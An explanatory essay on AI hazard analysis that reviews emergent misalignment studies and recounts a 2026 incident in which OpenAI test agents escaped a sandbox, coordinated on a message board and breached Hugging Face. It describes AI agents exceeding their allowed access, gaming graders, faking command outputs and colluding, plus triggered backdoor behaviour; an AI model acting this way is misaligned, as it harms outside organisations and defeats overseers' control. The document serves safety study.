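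According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language press summary (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended, while the original rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original. It wrote that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. The researchers chose these questions, so 20% is not an estimate of how often an ordinary user would see such an answer.

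Flawed code alone did not produce the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up, notes that the effect was absent when the team trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes a further experiment in which the team trained models to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular trigger. Those models were strongly misaligned when the trigger was present but behaved normally otherwise, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have seen a normal model.

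If the firm had fine-tuned its coding agent on ten years of its own software, flaws included, its risk list would have had a row for insecure code. It would hardly have had one for the same agent recommending a dangerous dose of medicine to a customer in a chat window. Harmful advice was a familiar risk, but nobody had linked it to training on flawed code. The developer's pre-release tests would also have missed the problem, because the firm fine-tuned the agent after release.

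Before publication, the team described various possible results to AI safety researchers and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. After publication, many people said they had expected the results. *on emergent misalignment*, a commentary from the time, quotes a reader who calls the outcome fairly straightforward because the team had deliberately trained the model against its users' interests. It also quotes Evans's reply, which cites the survey. The survey is better evidence than the recollections of whether the results were foreseen, because the respondents did not know the results. However, the team ran the survey itself, and a rating of surprise is not a probability. The survey does suggest that a panel of specialists asked in 2024 to list the dangers of fine-tuning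 would probably have left this one out.

Researchers have since found a plausible mechanism, in which a model learns during its original training to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, and the narrow fine-tuning strengthens the villains. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for these characters inside four models using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns people can interpret. Fine-tuning on misaligned data had strengthened patterns linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened those linked to safety. When they amplified single patterns in a normal model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. Adjusting these patterns in a misaligned model brought it back almost to normal. They then searched a million web pages for text that activated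 the same patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

This is good evidence that the patterns can cause the behaviour, but it is much less helpful for predicting when fine-tuning will trigger them. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that researchers at Imperial College London got higher rates of misaligned answers from bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice than from insecure code. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes misaligned answers after training on data with no malicious content. A model trained on aesthetic preferences gave 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones (5.9%), and one trained on scatological preferences gave 47 out of 1,039 (4.5%), about the same as the 4% another group had found with deliberately misaligned code. Yet *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*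 (2026) cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein to replicate the effect in 12 openly available models, only two of which showed it consistently.

The size of the effect also depends on details that can seem irrelevant, such as the length of the training answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to cure the misalignment and make the model resist further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the cured model again. They also ran StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but its handling of harmful requests had barely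 changed. A company whose list of dangers included only compliance with harmful requests could have passed this model.

A developer can now add a row for emergent misalignment, but the likelihood column is still hard to fill. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the single misalignment rate researchers usually report depends on which model judges the answers, where they set the cut-off and which questions they ask. Two models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways, and one kind of behaviour can change a lot even when the overall rate is low.

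### Harms that build up slowly

A list organised around events can miss harm that has no obvious beginning. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a very powerful system escapes control. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption, gradually weaken the institutions a society relies on to recover. A moderate shock that the society could once have absorbed then causes irreversible collapse. An investigator who looked only for the trigger would identify the shock and overlook the years of damage before it.

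Harm that builds slowly can be large long before any collapse. Suppose a medical AI system delays the correct diagnosis for one patient in 10,000, and doctors use it in 50 million consultations a year. The system would then delay 5,000 diagnoses a year, and each delay would look like an ordinary medical error. No single case would reach a threshold for severe harm, and the cases would be spread out enough that no day would stand out.

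The companies' criteria also tend to select sudden harms. The Frontier Model Forum describes the frameworks as most useful where the impact could be instantaneous or irreversible, and OpenAI uses a similar test for its tracked categories. A slow harm can qualify if nobody could undo it. The difficult case is a slow harm that people could reverse at every stage but don't, because no stage seems bad enough to justify the effort.

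Accumulative risk is hard to apply as a concept because almost any social trend has several causes, and a broad enough account could blame AI for most such trends. An assessor needs something to measure, such as the rate of delayed diagnoses in clinics with and without the system, and needs to start measuring while there are still clinics without it to compare.

### Guidewords and what-if questions

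Engineers have several ways to lengthen a list without waiting for an accident. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical companies developed in the 1960s, a team goes through a design step by step. It combines the intended behaviour at each step with a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "less", and asks what could cause each deviation and what it would lead to. The method might produce the following for one line of the firm's plan, "the agent logs in to the test machine and runs the tests".

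| Guideword | Deviation | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| No | The login fails | The agent searches the machine for another login |
| More | The login opens more systems than it should | The agent reaches systems outside the firm |
| Less | The agent can change settings but not restore them | Nobody can quickly reverse a mistake |
| Other than | The agent uses a login issued for another purpose | It changes something on a supplier's network |
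| Late | The login still works after the job has finished | A later task inherits the access |

Three of these rows lead towards the forgotten supplier login that the firm's risk team had missed. The guidewords prompt people to ask questions that would otherwise seem too dull to raise, without containing any knowledge about logins themselves. Ideally, the network engineer is in the room when people ask these questions. The process takes time, since applying seven guidewords to a 40-step plan produces 280 questions.

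A structured what-if study (SWIFT) is looser than a HAZOP and covers more of a system in a day, but it depends more on who attends. A facilitator uses broader prompts, such as timing or amount, to get the group asking questions about the whole system. For example, the group might ask "What if the agent finishes while the reviewer is on holiday?" or "What if it opens 500 requests at once?" The group also records known risks, their sources and existing safeguards.

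HAZOP starts from what the designers intended, which is clear for a pump but much less so for a model that people use for thousands of purposes. Ziosi and colleagues say that the complexity and non-linear interactions of frontier systems can strain methods built for bounded, predictable ones. HAZOP also depends on the team knowing what a deviation can cause. A team that applied the guideword "other than" to the training data might well have listed "the examples contain insecure code" as the deviation and "the agent writes insecure code" as the consequence. Nobody knew at the time that training on such examples could also cause emergent misalignment.

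### Working backwards from the harm

Another approach, fishbone analysis, starts with the outcome. The team draws the harm as the head of a fish and the possible causes as its bones. The firm might start with "our agent disrupts another company" and then ask how the agent could reach another company. The supplier's network would be one of the few answers. This works even when the team doesn't know which fault will come first.

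AI developers do something similar in threat modelling. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that analysts work in two directions. They start with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that causes a financial crash, and ask how a model could contribute. They also start with a model's abilities and ask what harm could follow. Analysts can fill in the steps between the abilities and the disaster with forecasts, workshops with outside experts, and tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis.

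Fishbone analysis works backwards from a harm to its possible causes, so it can only explain harms that somebody has already thought of. It also suits causes that all lead to one event. Ziosi and colleagues report that Koessler and Schuett recommend it when uncertainty is high but consider it a poor fit for feedback effects such as competition between developers, where each company's haste is both a cause and a result of the others' haste.

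### Scanning the whole system

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these ideas in a method for general-purpose models. Because nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, assessors sample the possibilities evenly, using a taxonomy with four main branches. Capabilities are what the system can do, and domain knowledge is what it knows about fields such as biology or security. Affordances are its inputs, tools and surroundings, including internet access. Impact domains are what could be harmed, such as people's health, public institutions or ecosystems.

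For each entry, the assessors ask what would become possible if that aspect reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. For the firm, "access to networks" is an affordance. If the agent's access rose to that level and its skills stayed the same, it could reach the supplier. In deeper versions of the method, the assessors also examine pairs of aspects for dangers that neither creates alone.

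Wisakanto and colleagues also consider harm from an AI system that succeeds at its task, such as an agent that finds a forgotten login and uses it to make a test pass. They expect this to be the larger kind of harm, compared with harm from failures such as deleting the wrong database. They also expect it to be harder to test for, because a test usually checks whether a system does what its specification asks.

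For each danger, the assessors write out a path from the system to the harm, working forwards, backwards or both. They rate severity on six levels and likelihood on nine, from more than one in 10 to less than one in a trillion. Test results can support individual steps in the path; for instance, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that figure is partial evidence for one step. A spreadsheet converts each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9 and produces a report card, a table that counts the scenarios at each level, and a log of the reasoning.

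The report card gives the highest risk level found in each area, so that averaging doesn't hide one grave scenario. But a maximum doesn't show when many acceptable risks add up to an unacceptable one. A hundred scenarios at one risk level would get the same headline rating as a single scenario, although the table of counts would show how many there were. The method also explicitly covers slow harm by having assessors consider how small harms accumulate with mass use and how one error spreads when many organisations adopt similar models.

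The method's published spreadsheet was an alpha version in early user testing, and its designers had gathered comments from experts but not yet published case studies. They acknowledge that assessors may anchor on the listed categories, that two teams may reach different ratings, and that the method cannot fully deal with unknown unknowns. A thorough assessment also takes a lot of expert time. Researchers could test the method fairly by giving it to people who had not heard of a past surprise, such as emergent misalignment, and seeing whether they found it.

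### Testing without a fixed question

All these methods depend on people imagining what could go wrong. Open-ended testing can reveal failures that nobody imagined. Testers explore a model without deciding in advance which failure to look for, follow up anything odd, and then study it in a proper experiment. Emergent misalignment was discovered in roughly this way.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether such a search can succeed. They trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting known flaws in the systems that score models during training, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams found the aim. The fourth failed; it could converse with the model but had no access to its internals or training data. The result supports giving auditors that access. However, the teams knew there was something to find,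 which gave them a large advantage over auditors of ordinary products.

Automated behavioural audits explore a model's behaviour at greater scale. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, one model plays the users and simulates the tools in a made-up situation, the model under test responds, and another model scores the transcript for dozens of qualities such as deception. Anthropic ran 111 starting scenarios on 14 models. Some models tried to report their employer for acts that were harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets, which few people would have written a test for.

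The audit still relies on two lists, the starting scenarios and the qualities that the judge scores. A strange behaviour outside both can go unnoticed unless a person reads the transcripts. The model under test may also recognise that the setting is artificial and change its behaviour. An audit of the finished model also reveals little about how a customer's fine-tuning will change it. A developer worried about another surprise like emergent misalignment would have to fine-tune copies on many kinds of data and audit each one.

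### Estimating what has not appeared yet

None of these searches shows how much remains to be found. A record of past incidents can give a rough answer, by a rule that Alan Turing devised during his wartime codebreaking and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose the firm has 200 incidents on file, sorted by type, and 30 of them are the only one of their type. The Good–Turing estimate is

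chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ 30 / 200 = 15%.

This is because 30 of the 200 incidents in the file are of a type that appears only once, so each would have surprised someone who knew only the other 199. If the next incident comes from the same source, it should have about a 15% chance of being a new type. The chance of at least one new type among the next ten incidents is about 80% (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

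If another 15 types appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives the estimate a 95% range of about 8% to 22%. It is still more useful than a blank row, because a firm that records 40 incidents a year can plan for about six that its list does not cover.

The estimate depends on how finely the firm sorts its incidents. If it treats every difference in detail as a new type, all 200 incidents are unique and the estimate is 100%. If it uses four broad types, none is unique and the estimate is zero. The firm should therefore choose a level of detail before it counts, based on a practical question such as whether two incidents call for the same safeguard.

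Reporting bias is a more serious problem for public records. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents, 40 of them one of a kind. Journalists like novelty, so 30 of those 40 reach the database, but only 170 of the 960 familiar ones do. One-of-a-kind incidents then make up 15% of the database but only 4% of all incidents. The bias can also run the other way if people don't recognise that an unfamiliar failure involved AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which tend to reflect public attention more than probability or severity.

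The next incident also does not always come from the same source as the others. If 20 of the firm's 30 unique incidents are among the 50 recorded since it connected the agent to its billing system, the chance that the next incident is a new type is probably nearer 40% than 15%. A new model could suddenly change that chance again.

Finally, the rule estimates frequency, not damage. Even if all 30 unique incidents were trivial, the next new type could do more damage than the other 200 combined, as happens with heavy-tailed losses. The calculation also leaves out slow harms, because they never appear as incidents.

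### Learning from near misses

Severe accidents are too rare to teach much, but less serious events can include most of the same steps. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at 9% power and somebody noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the core was unharmed. An engineer at the company that had supplied the reactor warned that the same mistake at full power could be far worse. His warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who had a reactor from the same supplier and went through almost the same sequence 18 months later.

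The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. Plants must report a wide range of faults, generally within 60 days. For each potentially serious one, analysts enter what failed into a risk model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed, leading to core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2002 inspectors at Davis-Besse found that acid in the cooling water had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The commission's analysts put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

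The firm could do the same. Suppose that ten times a year a destructive command gets past the permission check and the reviewing model, and the human reviewer stops it. If the reviewer misses one such command in 100, the ten near misses imply an average of one lost database every ten years. A count of actual losses could stay at zero for a decade. Likewise, a precursor analysis of the Space Shuttle would have counted each damaged booster seal towards the risk, even though those flights landed safely.

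The calculation relies on a model of the remaining safeguards, so any gap in the model is also a gap in the calculation. But a near miss can reveal such a gap without an accident, if analysts try to enter the event and find that the model has no place for it.

AI has no equivalent programme. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect public reports, but these seldom contain the technical detail needed for such a calculation. Most near misses inside companies never become public. Reporting duties under the EU Code and under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, have started to bring in more information.

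| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days, to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
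| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident or, under the Code, learns that its model was involved. Signatories to the Code must also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

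Most of these duties apply only after someone has been hurt or something has broken. Under SB 53, developers must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Code mentions near misses only as background to a serious incident. Neither SB 53 nor the Code would have required a report of emergent misalignment, because it appeared in an experiment and hurt nobody.

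Aviation goes much further. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system to which American pilots and controllers report their own mistakes, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This gives the people who see most near misses a reason to report them. California exempts SB 53 reports from its public records law, which may encourage candour, and from 2027 its emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year. Other developers would learn from it that an incident had occurred, but may not get enough detail to check their own systems for the same fault.

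## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Companies seldom publish their near misses, but OpenAI described several when it explained how agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI released a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The three agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, but these did not include how effective its safeguards were, so the explanation of why the safeguards failed comes from OpenAI alone.

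### The test and the breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent must use a specified flaw to retrieve hidden data. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. It relied instead on a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. The agents could still install software through a shared internal package service. OpenAI also had monitoring tools to detect suspicious activity and staff on call to respond.

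The agents exploited flaws in the package service to reach the internet. About 1,200 of them also used the service as a message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its production workers (programs that process datasets), took credentials and copied four private code repositories. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

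OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents already knew how to generate the answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

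| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left each other messages, reached the internet and created a repository on Hugging Face with other people's credentials | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the package service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
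| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI's timeline shows no alert |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a breach; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's systems | An alert led staff to start shutting down the tests |
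| 20 July | | Staff found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and connected the two incidents |

OpenAI took nine days from the first theft of data on 11 July to trace the breach, and Hugging Face had already shut the agents out by then. The alert on 19 July came from activity against OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI discovered the breach partly by luck. It would probably have learned of its role eventually, because Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation.

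### Which safeguards failed together

The package service was a common cause of several failures, but it doesn't explain all of them.

| Safeguard | What happened | Did it depend on the package service? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Agents got out | Yes |
| Isolation of agents from each other | Agents exchanged messages and files | Yes |
| Limited permissions | Agents became administrators | Yes |
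| Security monitoring | Raised alerts before and after the attack | No |
| Human response | Staff let a run continue, and leaders did not learn of the message board | No |
| Filters and other protections used in products | OpenAI had left them out of the test | No |

Counting the first three rows as separate layers would have overstated the protection. The service had to be reachable for agents to install software, and many of them used the same login, so a weakness there affected everyone at once. Monitoring worked independently and gave OpenAI at least two chances to stop the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

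The protections in the last row might have helped. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI tested these protections against an attack it already understood, and they are less likely to work as well against an unfamiliar one. OpenAI had a reason to leave the filters out, because testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try.

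OpenAI calls the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", naming impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. These causes were linked, because agents with tasks they could not solve looked for other routes and found the board. OpenAI also reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

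Training may have made the failures more dependent on each other. Some training tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents sometimes earned rewards for solving tasks by probing the systems around them. OpenAI found that this behaviour became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. The research model was also in training while agents could use the package service to reach the internet and each other. An early failure of containment may therefore have taught the model habits that made the later failure more likely. A fault tree of the test environment would miss this kind of dependence because it arises through the model's training.

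Commercial models' safety filters hindered Hugging Face's response to the breach. In an account quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, the company says it tried to analyse its logs with these models, but the filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to a model it ran itself.

Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the breach, found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made a command appear to produce a false result. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the agents altered what a command returned but not the stored log. Anyone reading that log would still see the false result. Wijk and colleagues found small, obvious experiments but could not rule out subtler ones. They also had to use GPT-5.6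 Sol for most of the analysis, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reviewing.

### What was without precedent

OpenAI describes the breach as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it "an attack unlike anything we've seen before", according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

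The scale of the cooperation was also new. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even with much more time.

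Yet people had imagined this kind of event for years. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, calls the expectation of such an incident an open secret among AI developers. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers had long warned of similar incidents, warnings which others often dismissed as hypothetical or alarmist. There were also partial precedents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

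OpenAI's most relevant evidence came from its own agents. By 26 May, they had crossed the boundary of the test environment, exchanged messages and used exposed credentials on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July breach. A programme like the US nuclear regulator's would still have classed it as a precursor and assessed how likely the remaining safeguards were to stop the next attempt. Because agents were already using other people's accounts, those safeguards depended largely on somebody noticing and stopping the run. When somebody did notice, a month later, the run was allowed to continue.

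### What the framework named and what it left out

OpenAI had listed the danger in general terms. The *Preparedness Framework* tracks cyber capability, which ExploitGym tests, and mentions that a model might get around the company's isolation and monitoring.

The framework was much weaker on the danger of the test itself. OpenAI did not plan to release the research model, and only a few employees used it, so the relevant rule was the one requiring safeguards while a Critical model is being developed. To find out whether a model is Critical, OpenAI has to test it with some protections switched off, so the test takes place before its result can trigger the required safeguards. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts took the breach as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached Critical capability. If they were right, the accident provided some of the evidence that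 the evaluation was meant to produce safely.

A firm could avoid this by treating every test of a possibly dangerous ability as a hazard and choosing containment for the worst plausible result. It would also need to reassess the risk during the run. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) cites Daniel Alabi, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, who argues that OpenAI relied on its initial assessment, although a long task can create new risks as an agent gains tools and access.

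Coordination among supposedly isolated agents was a larger gap, because the framework has no threshold for what many copies of a model can do together. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 that joined the attack were at most 3.5% of them. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began joined it. An estimate of how many agents would join, based on agents working alone, would have been far too low for agents in contact with each other. The board doesn't explain the whole difference, since the agents that found it were often already looking for ways to cheat. Still, many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly to help the others.

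Others had already described this hazard. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues listed network effects among the main risks of multi-agent systems, and OpenAI itself trains models to cooperate through an official tool. In Aven's terms, the agents' coordination was closer to a surprise for the analysts than to something unknown to everyone.

### Could OpenAI have foreseen it?

OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its first public statement. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, disputes this framing. She said in an interview with a broadcaster, summarised by the institute, that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". Common Dreams quotes her as saying that few people understand the existing limits of sandboxing. She also objects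 to calling the models "rogue" when OpenAI had given them the task and the access.

Keirstead, a security expert quoted in The Stack, says that high-security tests normally use hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. He also suggests that people or separate agents could place the necessary software in a read-only location. Either measure could have blocked the route to Hugging Face, even if nobody had predicted the particular flaws that the agents found. Keirstead wrongly inferred that nobody was monitoring the environment. OpenAI's staff received alerts and restarted the tests, which reflects little better on the company.

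The flaws in the task set were also partly known. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI counted fewer unsolved tasks than this, perhaps because models found other ways to obtain some of the answers. A developer who knew that many tasks could not be solved honestly could have expected persistent agents to look for ways to cheat, especially since OpenAI describes such cheating as a long-standing problem.

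"Perfectly prevented" is still an overstatement. Cutting the environment off from the internet would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents could still have cooperated and attacked other systems inside the environment. Some of OpenAI's research also needs limited access to outside material, so complete isolation would hinder that research. The agents also found several previously unknown flaws, which ordinary maintenance could not have fixed in advance.

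OpenAI and Khlaaf are partly answering different questions. The event had no close precedent, but most of the conditions that produced it were known. Within OpenAI, a team saw the message board in May and responders linked it to ExploitGym in June, but OpenAI says that in early July the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incidents. The people with the authority to stop the breach therefore did not foresee it, though others in the company already had much of the information needed to do so.

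### Breaches in other tests

Other companies' agents have also escaped and cooperated without authorisation. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that three Anthropic models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the first in April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. Wijk and colleagues also mention other companies' agents building improvised message boards.

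Companies sometimes hire the same outside specialists to build and run such tests. If one contractor gave several developers the same faulty test environment, their breaches would be closer to one failure than to several. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports OpenAI's statement that incidents involving the security-testing company Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, were separate from the Hugging Face breach. The technical report supports this, because the package service and the test environment were OpenAI's own. A shared contractor therefore cannot account for the Hugging Face breach. It could still connect some of the other incidents, but showing that would require evidence that they involved the same environment or the same mistake.

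Even without a shared contractor, these incidents are far from independent, because they involve capable models, cyber tasks and unusually weak restrictions, and developers train their models in similar ways. The incidents also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published how many comparable tests ended without a breach. Counting the 700 agents as 700 failures would be misleading too, since the agents influenced each other.

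Incidents like this can disprove the claim that this kind of sandbox was secure. They can't show how well the frameworks handle biological threats, or how often agents would attack outsiders in ordinary use, where more safeguards are active. They also can't show that a different framework would have prevented the breach. A company with no framework might have run the same test with less monitoring, or might never have run it.

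### The incident of 20 September

OpenAI had seen one repair fail before the attack on Hugging Face. On 5 and 6 July its staff removed the shared login from new work, blocked the vulnerable routes and rebuilt the package service, which erased the message board. Tests restarted on 7 July. Just after midnight the agents were on the internet again, and later that day they had a new message board. The repair had closed the known routes but had not changed the impossible tasks or the agents' habits. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company later considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security.

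By its August report, OpenAI had made broader repairs to its networks, isolation and monitoring. On 20 September, 25 days after the report, an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), and then paused other work with its most capable models.

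A query to a chatbot is a much smaller event than the breach of another company, and OpenAI disclosed the query within about a week. Its response may well have improved, although one incident is weak evidence of that. OpenAI again failed to prevent an escape, despite repairs designed to stop exactly this kind.

Repairs can be worthwhile but still fail to prevent the next escape when many agents are looking for a way out. Suppose an environment has ten unknown routes to the internet, and each of 1,000 agents independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding any given route. At least one agent is almost certain to get out. If engineers close nine of the routes, the chance that some agent finds the last one is still 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With a message board, the agent that finds it can also tell the other 999.

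## Hazard analysis based on how a system is controlled

Engineers can close only the escape routes they know about. But they can also ask who would notice if an AI agent escaped by any route, who could stop it, and whether the order to stop would arrive in time. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built a theory of accidents and a method of hazard analysis around questions like these.

### Accidents as inadequate control

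Leveson treats an accident as a failure to enforce safety constraints, the limits within which a system has to stay, whereas older methods mostly trace an accident back to parts that failed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes her model as a loop. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, gives orders to a process and receives feedback about what the process is doing. The controller chooses each order based on its beliefs about the state of the process, which are called its process model.

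At the firm with the coding agent, the human reviewer is a controller whose orders are approvals and rejections and whose feedback is the agent's log. If the log arrives late, or the reviewer's beliefs about the agent are out of date, the reviewer can approve a dangerous command while following every instruction. Similarly, the light on the control panel at Three Mile Island was misleading even though it worked as designed.

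Harm can occur even when nothing has broken. Suppose the firm asks the agent to free up storage by deleting any data that nobody has opened for 90 days. The permission check allows this because deleting unused data is on its list of routine tasks. The reviewer reads the log that afternoon, within the 24 hours the firm's policy allows. By then the agent has deleted the customer archive, which staff open only for the yearly audit. An analyst who listed the ways each part could break would not find this sequence.

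Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system and that reliable parts are not enough to produce it. Perrow also stressed interactions between parts, but he doubted that organisations could manage them. Leveson designed her method to help people find dangerous interactions in advance.

### Four steps, applied to a late order to stop

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method based on how a system is controlled. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. The paper defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. It considers estimating this risk numerically, as SaferAI did for cyberattacks, but there is no agreed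 way to divide loss of control into steps, and no catastrophic case has happened.

The company in the study is a composite drawn from public documents. It already monitors its agents, has people review their code and restricts what some of them can run.

The analysis begins with losses, outcomes the company cannot accept. Carlucci and colleagues list six, including loss of human control over the company's software and infrastructure. They then list eight hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual abilities or autonomy. Another is that the agent works faster than the company can detect a problem and intervene. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as a rule that safeguards must match the model in use.

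Next, the analysts draw the control structure, with orders going down and feedback coming up. In this case, a safety and security team is at the top. Below it, an engineer directs the agent, which writes code and runs commands. The safety team can stop the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The engineer can also stop the agent, send it instructions or change its permissions.

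In the third step, the analysts ask how each order could be unsafe. STPA has four prompts for this, which work much like the guidewords in a HAZOP. The table applies the four prompts to the safety team's order to stop the agent.

| Prompt | Unsafe version of the order |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent is producing harmful output and the team does not stop it |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The team stops an agent that is working normally |
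| Given too early, too late or out of order | The team stops the agent after it has already produced harmful output |
| Ended too soon or applied too long | None listed |

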